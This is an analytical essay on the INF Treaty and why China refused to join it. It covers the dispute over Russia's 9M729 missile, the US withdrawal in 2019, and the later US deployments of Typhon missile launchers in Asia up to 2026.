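When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, China had a small force of such missiles with nuclear warheads, and Washington was far more worried about the Soviet Union. China never joined the INF Treaty, and thirty years later it had well over a thousand of these missiles, most of them with conventional warheads. By then, American commanders were telling Congress that the treaty put them at a disadvantage in the Pacific. The dispute resembled the one over the ABM Treaty, except that some Americans now wanted the same kind of weapon that China had built.

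### What the treaty banned and left free

The Congressional Research Service notes that the INF Treaty, despite its name, covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. Each party also had to destroy the launchers and their support equipment.

The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* lists the missile types that the treaty named for elimination. The main American ones were the Pershing II ballistic missile and a ground-launched cruise missile, and the main Soviet one was the SS-20. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American by the count in Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. On-site inspections continued until 2001.

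The treaty did not stay strictly bilateral. After the Soviet Union dissolved, the United States treated twelve former Soviet republics as successor states, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia in carrying out the treaty. The parties therefore had some experience adapting its procedures to more members, though the new members had just inherited its obligations.

Leaving ships and aircraft out of the ban suited the United States, which had the stronger navy, more than it suited China. China expected to fight close to its own coast, where it could fire missiles from lorries on the mainland, while the United States had to bring its forces across an ocean.

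### China's missiles within the banned range

When the two superpowers signed the treaty, China's main missile in this class was the DF-3, a liquid-fuel weapon that took hours to prepare. (DF stands for Dongfeng, "east wind".) China had aimed it at the Soviet Union and American bases in Asia. The solid-fuel DF-21, which a crew could move and launch much faster, began to replace the DF-3 in the early 1990s.

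China then began building conventional missiles in large numbers, mainly for use against Taiwan. It fired several DF-15s into the sea near the island during the crisis of 1995 and 1996. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 350 short-range ballistic missiles in 2002 and roughly 1,000 by late 2007. The number then levelled off, and China put more effort into missiles that could reach American bases in Japan, ships at sea and eventually Guam.

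| Missile | In service from about | Range | Warhead | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-3 | 1971 | 3,000 km | Nuclear | Soviet Far East, US bases in Asia |
| DF-21, DF-21A | 1991 | 1,750 km or more | Nuclear | Russia, India, US bases in Asia |
| DF-15 | Early 1990s | 600 km | Conventional | Taiwan |
| DF-11A | Late 1990s | 600 km | Conventional | Taiwan |
| DF-21C | Mid-2000s | 1,500 km or more | Conventional | Bases in Japan |
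| CJ-10 (cruise missile) | Late 2000s | 1,500 km or more | Conventional | Bases in Japan and South Korea |
| DF-21D | 2010 | 1,500 km or more | Conventional | Aircraft carriers and other ships |
| DF-16 | Early 2010s | 800 to 1,000 km | Conventional | Taiwan, Okinawa |
| DF-26 | 2016 | Up to 4,000 km | Nuclear or conventional | Guam, ships |

The ranges and dates are approximate, and American analysts inferred the targets from range and basing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called these missiles fundamental to Chinese strategy because they would endanger American forces that intervened in a regional war. The passage appears in The National Interest's *China's Missiles Are a Dumb Reason for America to Quit the INF*. The commission considered the conventional missiles a more serious problem for the United States than the nuclear ones. It cited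 an estimate that China had about 120 land-based missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, most of them ICBMs, which the treaty did not ban.

### Why officials gave different shares

American officials gave very different figures for the share of China's missiles that the treaty would have banned. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, testified in 2017 that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles and that 95% of its rocket force's missiles would violate the treaty, according to Brookes (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, a Heritage Foundation lecture. Fox News' *Adm. Harris* reports that he put the share at 90% of land-based missiles in April 2017, and in 2018 he told a House committee that it was over 90%. But in October 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, told a Moscow press conference that it was between a third and a half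 of China's "ballistic missile capability", according to the transcript in Interfax's *U.S. National Security Advisor John Bolton* (2018).

The Pentagon's 2018 report on China's armed forces gives estimates by class that help to explain the gap.

| Class | Range | Missiles | Launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | 300 to 1,000 km | 1,000–1,200 | 250–300 |
| Medium-range ballistic | 1,500 km or more | 200–300 | 100–125 |
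| Intermediate-range ballistic | 3,000 km or more | 16–30 | 16–30 |
| Ground-launched cruise | 1,500 km or more | 200–300 | 40–55 |
| ICBM | About 5,500 km or more | 75–100 | 50–75 |

These estimates add up to between 1,491 and 1,930 missiles. If everything except the ICBMs counts as INF-range, the share is 95% for both totals. This matches Harris's higher figure, so he was probably counting individual missiles and including all short-range ones. That slightly overstates the share, because some of the oldest short-range missiles could not fly 500 km.

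Bolton's figure leaves out cruise missiles, but that alone barely changes the share, since INF-range weapons would still make up about 94% of China's ballistic missiles. The share is much lower only if short-range missiles are also left out. Medium- and intermediate-range missiles together account for 17 to 20% of China's ballistic missiles and 28 or 29% of its ballistic missile launchers. The launcher share is closest to Bolton's "one third", though still below it. Bolton did not explain his calculation, and by "capability" he may have meant something other than a count.

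Harris's figure fairly describes what China would have had to destroy if it had joined the treaty, but it is a poor measure of the danger to American forces because about two-thirds of the missiles it includes were short-range, mostly facing Taiwan. Only the 16 to 30 intermediate-range missiles could reach Guam, about 3,000 km from the Chinese mainland.

### Russia's complaint and the invitation of 2007

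Russia complained about other countries' missiles well before American officials made China a reason to reconsider the treaty. In 2005 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, reportedly raised the possibility of withdrawal with Donald Rumsfeld. In a speech in Munich in February 2007, President Putin said that North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel had missiles of a kind that only Russia and the United States had renounced. He did not mention China, presumably to avoid offending an important partner, although China had more of these missiles than any country on his list and shares a long border with Russia.

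That same month General Yuri Baluyevsky, then chief of the Russian general staff, said that Russia might leave the treaty and linked this to the American plan to put interceptors in Poland. Russia therefore had mixed motives. Its neighbours were acquiring missiles that it could not match on land, but it was also using the threat to leave to put pressure on Washington over missile defence.

Oneindia (2007) reported that Russia had been pressing the United States to rewrite the INF Treaty to include more countries. In October 2007 Putin told the American secretaries of state and defense that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty unless others joined. On 25 October the two governments issued a joint statement, circulated as the United Nations' *Joint United States-Russian Statement on the Treaty on the Elimination of Intermediate-Range* (2007). They reaffirmed their support for the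 treaty but noted that it was "limiting the actions only of a few States" while more and more countries acquired the kinds of missiles it banned. They invited all interested countries to discuss "imparting a global character" to the treaty by giving up such missiles and destroying any they had.

The invitation named no country, set no date for talks and offered nothing in return for joining. The two delegations presented it a little differently. According to the United Nations' *Number of Missiles Relevant to Treaty Grows ‘Quantitatively and Qualitatively’ Each Day* (2007), the Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, called on other countries to consider joining the ban, while the American representative, Christina Rocca, said the statement was meant to focus attention on the dangers of missile proliferation, a more modest aim.

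Russia presented draft elements of a global treaty in Geneva early the next year, and France's President Sarkozy proposed negotiations on a similar ban. Neither led to an agreement. At a summit in April 2008, Bush and Putin promised a "high-level dialogue" on current and future missiles in this range (White House, 2008). Bolton later said that the Bush administration had considered a wider treaty as early as 2004, when he was its senior arms control diplomat, but that its efforts then and shortly afterwards "all failed".

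The countries that had missiles of this range had little reason to join. France and Britain could have joined easily, but they no longer had any ground-launched missiles of this range to give up. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea often had their main enemies within 5,500 km, and these missiles were among their most important weapons. The United States and Russia could give them up and still threaten each other with ICBMs, but Pakistan could not have replaced them so easily. Each of these countries would also have wanted its own rivals to join, and India would have wanted both Pakistan and China to give up theirs first or at the same time.

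The American government later concluded that Russia had started testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile in 2008, within about a year of the joint statement. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty. If the American account is right, the Russian government was inviting others to give up these weapons while preparing to build one. Its worry about neighbouring arsenals could still have been sincere, since a new missile was one way to counter them.

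### Why China refused

China wanted the treaty to continue but did not want to join it. The senior Chinese official Yang Jiechi told the Munich Security Conference in February 2019 that China was "opposed to the multilateralisation of the INF" (Liu, *Why China won’t sign up to save a cold war nuclear missile*). The foreign ministry praised the treaty's contribution to strategic stability and urged Russia and the United States to settle their differences. Bolton thought this predictable and told reporters that he would probably want the United States to stay in the treaty too if he lived in Beijing.

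China refused to join the treaty mostly because it would have given up far more missiles than the United States or Russia. By the Pentagon's estimates, it would have had to destroy about 1,400 to 1,800 missiles, nearly everything in its rocket force apart from its ICBMs. The United States had no such missiles left to destroy, and Russia said it had none. The Soviet Union had also given up more missiles than the United States under the 1987 treaty, but in return the United States gave up its Pershing IIs, which Soviet military leaders greatly feared. The United States had no comparable missiles in the same class to offer China.

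Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, objected that the treaty mainly concerned land-based missiles, while Russia and the United States also had missiles at sea and in the air. A treaty that banned China's main conventional weapon but permitted the American ones would have made China weaker in a war over Taiwan. Brookes, who favoured leaving the treaty, agreed that China would lose its advantage over American allies and Russia by joining. According to Brookes, China described its missiles as defensive and said nobody would "blackmail" it into an agreement.

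Chinese distrust of arms control was another obstacle to bringing China into a treaty. Zhao (2018), in *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty*, reported a common view in Beijing that the great powers only pay lip service to arms control and that Russia and the United States had both long been preparing a way out of the INF Treaty. Many Chinese strategists regarded such agreements as power politics. Zhao, a Chinese scholar then based in Beijing, thought this attitude was a fundamental barrier. He also pointed out that China had benefited from a system that restrained the two largest powers and left China free to build up its own forces, and that it could not expect this to last.

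China might have been more interested in a different offer, such as a common limit on missiles launched from ships and aircraft as well as from land. But that would have restricted weapons the American military relied on, and the United States never proposed it. China's refusal therefore shows that it would not accept the INF Treaty as written, but it is weaker evidence that no limit on Chinese missiles was possible.

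### The case for American launchers in Asia

The military argument for leaving the treaty started with the vulnerability of American bases. According to 2015 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the United States had a very large conventional advantage in East Asia after the Cold War, and China's missiles were a major reason it was shrinking. American aircraft operated from a few airfields. The largest, on Okinawa, was within range of China's medium-range missiles and some of its shorter-range ones, and a successful attack on the runways would ground the aircraft. Aircraft carriers could move, but the DF-21D threatened them too.

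Mobile ground launchers might survive such an attack because, unlike airfields, whose locations China knows, they can hide and move after firing. In the Gulf War of 1991, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks and never confirmed that they had destroyed one. Satellites and drones have improved since then, and an island offers fewer hiding places than the Iraqi desert, so the advantage would probably be smaller in the western Pacific. But China would still have to find many small targets instead of a few large ones.

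Magazine depth, the number of missiles a force can fire before it runs out, was a second advantage. An American destroyer has about 90 launch tubes, needs many of them for air defence, and in 2018 had to return to port to reload. In a hypothetical case, a destroyer carries 30 land-attack cruise missiles and takes ten days to reload and come back. In the same ten days, a ground unit with four lorries, each carrying four missiles, could fire 160 if it reloaded once a day. It could do this only if the missiles were already in storage nearby, where China might attack them.

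Ground launchers would also be a cheap way to add to the force. A destroyer costs about $2 billion, and a lorry with launch tubes costs a tiny fraction of that. The saving is smaller than the difference in price, because the United States already had the ships and a cruise missile costs roughly the same wherever it is fired from. Using lorries would also free ships and aircraft for jobs that a lorry cannot do, such as hunting submarines.

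Some advocates wanted to make China spend more of its military budget on defences. China had put much of that budget into offensive missiles, partly because the United States could not threaten it with similar ones. If American missiles could reach targets deep inside the country, China might have to buy more air defences and strengthen more of its bases, which would leave less money for weapons that threaten Taiwan or the US Navy. Zhao warned that Chinese observers would see this plan as a deliberate offensive threat and respond in kind.

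When Senator Tom Cotton asked Admiral Harris at a hearing in April 2017 how many missiles of the banned range he had, Harris answered "I have none, sir". A year later he said that the United States had "no ground-based capability that can threaten China", as quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *PACOM Chief*. He also worried that the treaty would obstruct American work on hypersonic weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PACOM Boss Says INF Treaty Is Outdated*. It was less clear that the treaty would do so, because an unpowered glider might not fit its definition of either a ballistic missile or a cruise missile.

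### The case against

The strongest evidence against the argument came from the Pentagon. After a hearing in March 2017, Representative Mike Rogers asked General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether the treaty stopped the military from meeting any of its requirements. In a written answer published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Selva replied, "There are no military requirements we cannot currently satisfy." He explained that the military needed to hit targets at these ranges but did not have to do so from the ground.

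Critics of withdrawal often quoted only that part. Selva also wrote that ground-based missiles would increase the flexibility and scale of American strikes, and that the treaty would restrict the military's ability to field them if major political changes created a specific need. He and Harris contradicted each other less than it seems. Harris was saying that the United States had no ground-launched missiles to compare with China's, which is compatible with Selva's view that it could meet its military needs with other weapons.

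The United States had plenty of missiles that could be launched from ships and aircraft. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists pointed to the sea-launched Tomahawk, with a range of about 1,600 km, and the air-launched JASSM-ER, which can fly more than 900 km. The Pentagon owned thousands of Tomahawks and JASSMs. Advocates of ground launchers rightly pointed out that these weapons have weaknesses. Both fly at about the cruising speed of a passenger jet or slower, so a Tomahawk takes nearly two hours to fly its full range, while a ballistic missile covers the same distance in minutes. They also depend on ships and airfields that China's missiles threaten. But the treaty allowed the United States to put faster missiles on ships and submarines.

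The United States also had no obvious place to put the new launchers. It could use Guam without asking another government, but a ground-launched Tomahawk there could not reach China. Reaching China from Guam would require a new, more expensive missile with about twice the range, and the island is only about 50 km long. Shorter-range missiles would have to be based in Japan, South Korea or the Philippines. Zhao noted that the United States lacked suitable sites of its own and would need to persuade allies, who would become more likely targets. When South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence battery, China retaliated by restricting tourism and trade, even though the system was defensive. By late 2018 no Asian ally had offered to host the missiles.

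Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist, argued in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the INF Treaty* that the treaty existed only to keep the nuclear relationship between Russia and the United States stable. He saw China's missiles as no reason to give up that stability, because China had no nuclear force that could upset the nuclear balance in Asia, which heavily favoured the United States. Kulacki was right about the nuclear balance, but most advocates of ground launchers were worried about a conventional war over Taiwan or the South China Sea, in which a larger American nuclear arsenal would be of limited help.

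China's likely response was a more serious objection to their plan. Zhao reported that Chinese strategists feared nearby American missiles could destroy China's small nuclear force on the ground, even with conventional warheads, and that this would push China to build more nuclear weapons. He also thought China was confident of winning a long competition in this class of missile because of its geography and existing missile programmes. The United States would have to ship each new missile across the Pacific, while China could put its own on lorries at home.

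The case for leaving the INF Treaty over China was weaker than the case for leaving the ABM Treaty over North Korea, if need is judged, as in the launcher example, by whether permitted weapons could do the task. No weapon permitted under the ABM Treaty could have protected all fifty states from a long-range missile. The INF Treaty banned weapons that might have been cheaper and harder to destroy than the alternatives, but the United States already had other ways to hit Chinese targets. How much the ban mattered depended on how many targets the United States would have to hit in a war and how many of its ships and airfields would survive the first days. Selva did not address either question in his answer.

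### Proposals to change the treaty

Despite his complaint, Harris called in April 2017 for the United States to renegotiate the treaty rather than withdraw, and he said that it was right to comply in the meantime. Two obvious changes to the terms would have let both parties respond to China.

One option was to limit the treaty's ban to Europe. Russia and the United States could then have kept missiles in Asia, where each had a possible use for them. In 1985 the Soviet Union had offered to freeze its missiles in Asia as long as the strategic situation there did not change, a condition that would have let it respond to a Chinese build-up. The two governments later gave up regional limits, partly because of objections from Asian allies, which Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, recalled before the House Armed Services Committee (2014).

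Those objections still applied thirty years later, because Russian missiles in the Far East could reach Japan. The worries about verification and about mobile launchers returning to Europe in a crisis also remained.

The other way was to allow conventional missiles and ban only nuclear ones. This would have given the Pentagon the weapons it wanted for a war with China. But a launcher looks much the same whatever warhead its missile carries, and a government under attack might respond before it knew whether the warhead was nuclear. Russia would also have gained the right to aim conventional missiles at NATO's airfields and ports.

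The United States and Russia had a reasonable opportunity to try one of these changes between 2007 and 2013, when both were complaining about outside states and the United States had not yet accused Russia of cheating. Instead, they jointly proposed that more countries accept the existing ban, the solution least likely to appeal to countries that would have to give up missiles. The United States still had little interest in ground launchers for Asia in 2007. By the time that interest had grown, the United States was accusing Russia of a violation, and few American politicians wanted to reward Russia with looser terms.

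In an August 2011 *Wall Street Journal* article, Bolton and Paula DeSutter, a former State Department official, argued that the United States should either bring more countries into the treaty or leave it in order to rebuild American missile forces. They were concerned about Iran and North Korea as well as China. Bolton already knew that earlier attempts to expand the treaty had failed, so in practice he was recommending withdrawal. This was three years before the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation, so Russian cheating is unlikely to have been his original reason. The Arms Control Association's *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* describes him as a forceful, longtime critic of the treaty. He became President Trump's national security adviser in April 2018.

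## The US exit from the INF Treaty and its results, 2018 to 2026

Six months after John Bolton became national security adviser, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He complained that Russia was violating it and that China was not bound by it. When the United States gave formal notice in February 2019, officials cited only Russia's conduct as the reason. People have disagreed since about how much China influenced the decision.

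### From the announcement to the end of the treaty

On 19 October 2018, the day before Trump commented publicly, the *New York Times* reported that the administration planned to leave the treaty partly to counter a Chinese arms build-up. The Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. to Tell Russia it is Leaving Landmark INF Treaty* (2018) includes the article. The next day, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's *Policy Alert #176* (2018), Trump told a campaign rally in Nevada that Russia had been breaking the treaty for years. He then told reporters that China's absence from it was another of his reasons for leaving. NTD quoted him as calling it unacceptable to keep to the agreement "if Russia is doing it and if China is doing it". He added that the United States would have to develop missiles the treaty banned unless both countries proposed that nobody build them.

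The announcement surprised allies in Europe and Asia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). Japanese officials called the withdrawal "undesirable" and feared that it would speed up an arms race with Russia and China. Their reaction is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese missiles made the exit necessary, since many of those missiles could hit American bases in Japan.

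The United States had planned to give notice of withdrawal on 4 December, after a meeting of NATO foreign ministers. Chancellor Angela Merkel and other European leaders asked it to allow more time for talks with Russia. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead declared Russia in material breach that day and gave it 60 days to comply. NATO's foreign ministers said they strongly supported this finding. In October, the alliance's secretary general had only called a Russian violation the "most plausible assessment".

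On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. The treaty let a party test a cruise missile to ranges over 500 km from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was intended for ships or aircraft. According to Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Coats said that Russia had probably begun developing the missile by the mid-2000s and that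 it had completed the flight tests by 2015.

Russia at first denied that the missile existed. After the United States published the missile's designation in late 2017, Russia said the 9M729 was an upgrade of a permitted missile and had flown less than 480 km when tested to its maximum range. At a meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile if the United States showed that the Mk-41 launchers at its missile defence site in Romania could not fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. American officials refused because an inspection would not show how far the 9M729 could fly, and insisted that Russia destroy the missiles and their launchers. Russia later showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists, but no American officials attended.

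Later evidence supports the American account. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing 9M729 missiles at Ukraine, and Reuters reported a Ukrainian claim that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, but a flight of even half that distance would contradict what Russia told the United States about the missile's range.

### American policy before October 2018

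The United States raised the missile with Russia in 2013 and in July 2014 publicly accused it of violating the treaty. For the next four years, under both Obama and Trump, Washington said it wanted to bring Russia back into compliance. The Pentagon studied possible military responses, and the treaty's commission for disputes met in November 2016 and again in December 2017. By then Russia had started deploying the missile. According to CSIS, Western officials counted four battalions by January 2019.

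In December 2017 the Trump administration adopted what it called an integrated strategy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the strategy had three parts: further diplomacy, economic measures against organisations that had helped develop or produce the 9M729, and research on a conventional ground-launched missile. The treaty permitted this research as long as the United States did not test or build the missile. The administration promised to end the research and the economic measures if Russia complied with the treaty, which a senior State Department official called "a pillar of international security and stability".

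James Mattis, Trump's first secretary of defense, considered Russia's violation a serious threat to allies and to arms control, but told senators in early 2017 that it would not give Russia a significant military advantage. By October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable". Even then, he said the United States would need to match Russia's missiles only if Russia did not return to compliance.

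Congress ordered the Pentagon to start a programme for a ground-launched missile of INF range, and in 2018 it declared that Russia was in material breach and that the United States was legally entitled to suspend the treaty. It presented both measures as responses to Russia. Admiral Harris had complained about China's missiles in 2017, so China was already part of the military debate, but it was not part of the government's formal dispute with Moscow.

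### Was China the real reason?

The official US position was that Russia's violation was sufficient reason to leave. A White House fact sheet cited nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings without result. In his *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019), Esper called the withdrawal "a direct result" of Russian violations. This argument is reasonable, since a ban that only one party obeys is hardly worth keeping, and Russia had gone from testing the missile to deploying it in some numbers.

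The violation does not explain the timing of the withdrawal decision very well. The United States had tolerated it for more than four years, and its strategy for responding was ten months old. The main change in 2018 was in the White House. The Arms Control Association judged that the decision was made quickly and showed Bolton's strong influence. He had called for withdrawal in 2011, partly because of China.

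That history also suggests that China was an early motive for withdrawal rather than an argument officials added later. The *New York Times* had reported the China motive a day before Trump announced his plan to withdraw. When the administration confirmed the plan in February 2019, *U.S. to Suspend Obligations Under 1987 Nuclear Treaty With Russia* (Gordon and McBride, 2019) cited current and former officials who connected it with possible new missiles to counter China. The China argument was new in October 2018 only in comparison with the official policy of the previous four years.

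If anything, officials played China down as the withdrawal became more formal. The State Department's statement of 2 August, reposted in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), attributes the notice of withdrawal to Russia's "continuing violation". VOA also quoted Pompeo as saying, in the language of the supreme interests clause, that Russia's noncompliance "jeopardizes U.S. supreme interests".

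The United States could have listed Chinese missiles in its withdrawal notice among the extraordinary events that led it to leave, much as it had cited other countries' missiles when it left the ABM Treaty. But only Russia's breach could justify suspending the INF Treaty until the withdrawal took effect. Relying on that breach also kept NATO together, because European governments could support a finding against Russia, while missiles in Asia gave them little reason to give up a treaty that protected Europe. China's absence from the notice is therefore poor evidence that China did not matter to the decision.

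Better evidence suggests that China was not the main reason. Defense One's *A 'New INF' with China* (2019) reports that Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in February 2019 that there were no talks with China about these missiles and that "the focus is on Russia". The United States had no missile ready to deploy in Asia and no ally that had agreed to take one. General Selva had told Congress that the military could already meet its requirements. A government that urgently needed ground launchers against China would presumably have prepared more thoroughly. But the United States had no new missile ready for Europe either, so the same objection applies to the Russian explanation.

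Chinese missiles were most likely one reason the US left the treaty, and an important one for Bolton, while Russia's violation made leaving politically possible. Neither looks like a pretext, since Russia had built the missile and Trump spoke openly about China from the start. Without the violation, the administration would have had to persuade Congress and US allies to end a working treaty to gain weapons that the Pentagon found useful but had not said it needed.

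### If Russia had complied

If Russia had agreed in early 2019 to destroy its 9M729 missiles under inspection, the United States would probably have stayed in the treaty, at least for some years, though this is a judgement that no document can settle. Pompeo had publicly made withdrawal conditional on Russia's conduct, and the United States could have let its notice lapse without embarrassment. Merkel and other allied leaders would have pressed hard for it to do so. Joe Biden, who became president in January 2021 and extended New START within weeks, would have been unlikely to leave a treaty that Russia was observing.

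Russian compliance might not have kept the United States in the treaty. Trump's conditions in Nevada had included China, and Bolton would still have wanted to leave. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*, neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump's announcement. Even if Russian compliance had preserved it in 2019, China's force would have kept growing, and a later administration might well have withdrawn citing only China.

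### The first new missiles

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 km from an island off California. The test used a Mk-41, the type of launcher Russia had complained about in Romania. American officials said the Romanian installation could not fire a Tomahawk. That may be true, but the test made Russia's request to have the installation checked seem more reasonable than it had in January. On 12 December, the United States tested a ballistic missile to a similar distance.

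American officials expected the cruise missile to be ready to deploy about 18 months after the test and a new ballistic missile to take at least five years. They chose conventional warheads for both. The Army eventually developed or extended three systems.

| System | What it fires | Approximate range | Position under the INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typhon | Tomahawk cruise missiles and SM-6 missiles, from a mobile version of the Mk-41 | 1,600 km with the Tomahawk | Banned with the Tomahawk |
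| Dark Eagle | A rocket carrying a hypersonic glider | 2,800 km | Disputable, because the glider is unpowered |
| Precision Strike Missile | A ballistic missile fired from an existing rocket launcher | 499 km as designed, later more | Permitted until tested beyond 500 km |

The Army chose a range of 499 km for the Precision Strike Missile to comply with the INF Treaty, then flew it farther in October 2021. According to *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025), Russia has pointed out that this test would have brought every American HIMARS, the type of launcher used, under the treaty's prohibitions. Leaving the treaty therefore let the United States extend the missile's range without giving up a launcher that its army already used widely.

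The Army received its first Typhon battery in late 2022, nearly two years later than the 2019 forecast implied. A battery has four launchers with four missiles each. The Army had hoped to field Dark Eagle in 2023, but a series of failed and cancelled tests delayed it. Typhon was quicker because it combined a Navy launcher with missiles the Navy already had.

### Finding somewhere to put them

On 3 August 2019, the day after the treaty ended, Esper said he wanted to deploy ground-launched missiles in Asia, preferably within months. Within days the Australian government said it would not host them, and South Korea said it had no plans to consider the idea. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines also ruled out hosting them. In 2022 Jeffrey Hornung of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the American military, thought it unlikely that any of five US allies (Australia,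 Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand) would accept a permanent deployment.

The first Typhon arrived in the Philippines in April 2024, four years and eight months after the exit. It was sent for exercises on Luzon and stayed after they ended. Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who succeeded Duterte in 2022, had moved the country closer to the United States as Philippine and Chinese ships clashed in the South China Sea. From northern Luzon, a Tomahawk can reach Taiwan and much of China's southeastern coast.

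| Date | System | Place | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 onwards | Typhon | Luzon, Philippines | Exercises, then an extended stay |
| July 2025 | Typhon and Dark Eagle | Australia | Exercises |
| September 2025 | Typhon | Iwakuni, Japan | Exercise |
| June to September 2026 | Typhon | Kanoya, Japan | Exercises |
| From mid-October 2026, as planned | Typhon | Kadena, Okinawa | Storage |

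China objected to the first Japanese exercise (Chavez, 2025, *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan*). Russia protested the following year, sending Japan a note on 3 September that demanded the removal of the launchers from Kyushu, the southern island where Kanoya is, according to Xinhua's *Russia protests U.S. Typhon deployment in Japan* (2026). Japan instead announced that the launchers would stay in the country and move to the American air base at Kadena around the middle of October.

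The Japanese government has been careful to call this storage. Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said the launchers would not be at Kadena permanently and no unit to operate them would be stationed there, according to Japan Today's *U.S. Typhon missile system to be stored at Okinawa air base*. He also said keeping them on Okinawa would help show how quickly American forces could deploy, which suggests that storage also has a military purpose. Kadena's mayor demanded that the government drop the plan. According to Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026), he noted that the government had set no end date and feared that storage would become a permanent deployment.

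Hornung's forecast has held up if "permanent" is taken literally. Exercises, extended stays and storage have given the United States some of the benefits of permanent deployment with less political trouble for the host, but the host can refuse the next visit. Allies can also build their own missiles. South Korea, which was outside the INF Treaty, already had ground-launched missiles with ranges above 500 km while the treaty was in force.

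### What the United States gained in Asia

The United States can now threaten Chinese ships and bases from trucks on allied islands, which gives Chinese planners more places to watch. The treaty prevented this. So far, though, the exit has increased the number of places the United States can fire from more than it has increased firepower. The first Typhon battery can fire only 16 missiles before reloading, and it uses Tomahawks, which the Navy could already launch from ships and submarines.

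China's force grew much faster. The estimates below come from the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese armed forces, the second of which was published in December 2024.

| Class of Chinese missile | 2018 report | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | 1,000–1,200 | 900 |
| Medium-range ballistic | 200–300 | 1,300 |
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 16–30 | 500 |
| Ground-launched cruise | 200–300 | 400 |
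| Total | 1,416–1,830 | 3,100 |

The number of missiles roughly doubled, but the change in the mix of ranges matters more. By 2024 most were medium- or intermediate-range, and China had about 500 in the class that can reach Guam.

The American exit probably did not cause this growth. The Pentagon had already raised its estimate of China's intermediate-range missiles to between 80 and 160 in its May 2019 report, while the treaty was still in force, and China built most of the rest before the first Typhon reached Asia. The exit did not slow the growth either, or bring China into talks on the three-way ban that Trump had mentioned in Nevada. Supporters of the withdrawal can fairly say that the new figures are a better argument for American launchers than those of 2018 were, but the new figures also show that a few batteries can do little to match China missile for missile.

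### Russia's moratorium

After the treaty ended, President Putin promised that Russia would not deploy INF-range missiles in any region until the United States had deployed them there, and invited the United States to make the same promise. NATO governments rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, which Russia did not count as an INF-range missile. In October 2020 Putin suggested mutual inspections, in which NATO could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russia could check the American launchers in Romania and Poland.

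In December 2021, while its army was gathering near Ukraine, Russia proposed a different bargain. Neither Russia nor the United States would place missiles of the kind the INF Treaty had banned abroad, or in any part of its own territory from which they could hit the other. These terms would have restricted the United States far more than Russia. American missiles would have had to stay out of Europe and most of Asia, while Russia could have kept missiles aimed at Berlin or Warsaw because those could not reach the United States. The American government still said it was willing to discuss limits on these missiles, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

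On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry said the country no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. It cited the Typhon in the Philippines and the July exercises in Australia. It also cited an American plan to station Typhon and Dark Eagle in Germany from 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025). Russia thus used missiles that the United States had sent to Asia mainly because of China to help justify new missiles of its own. Britain's problem with European submarines in 1936 had similarly led to larger navies in the Pacific.

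Russia gave this justification after it had already fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. On 1 August 2025, three days before the announcement, Putin said that serial production had begun. The missile can carry up to six nuclear warheads and probably has a range of around 3,500 km, according to *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025). Lewis and his colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield in Belarus as its likely base.

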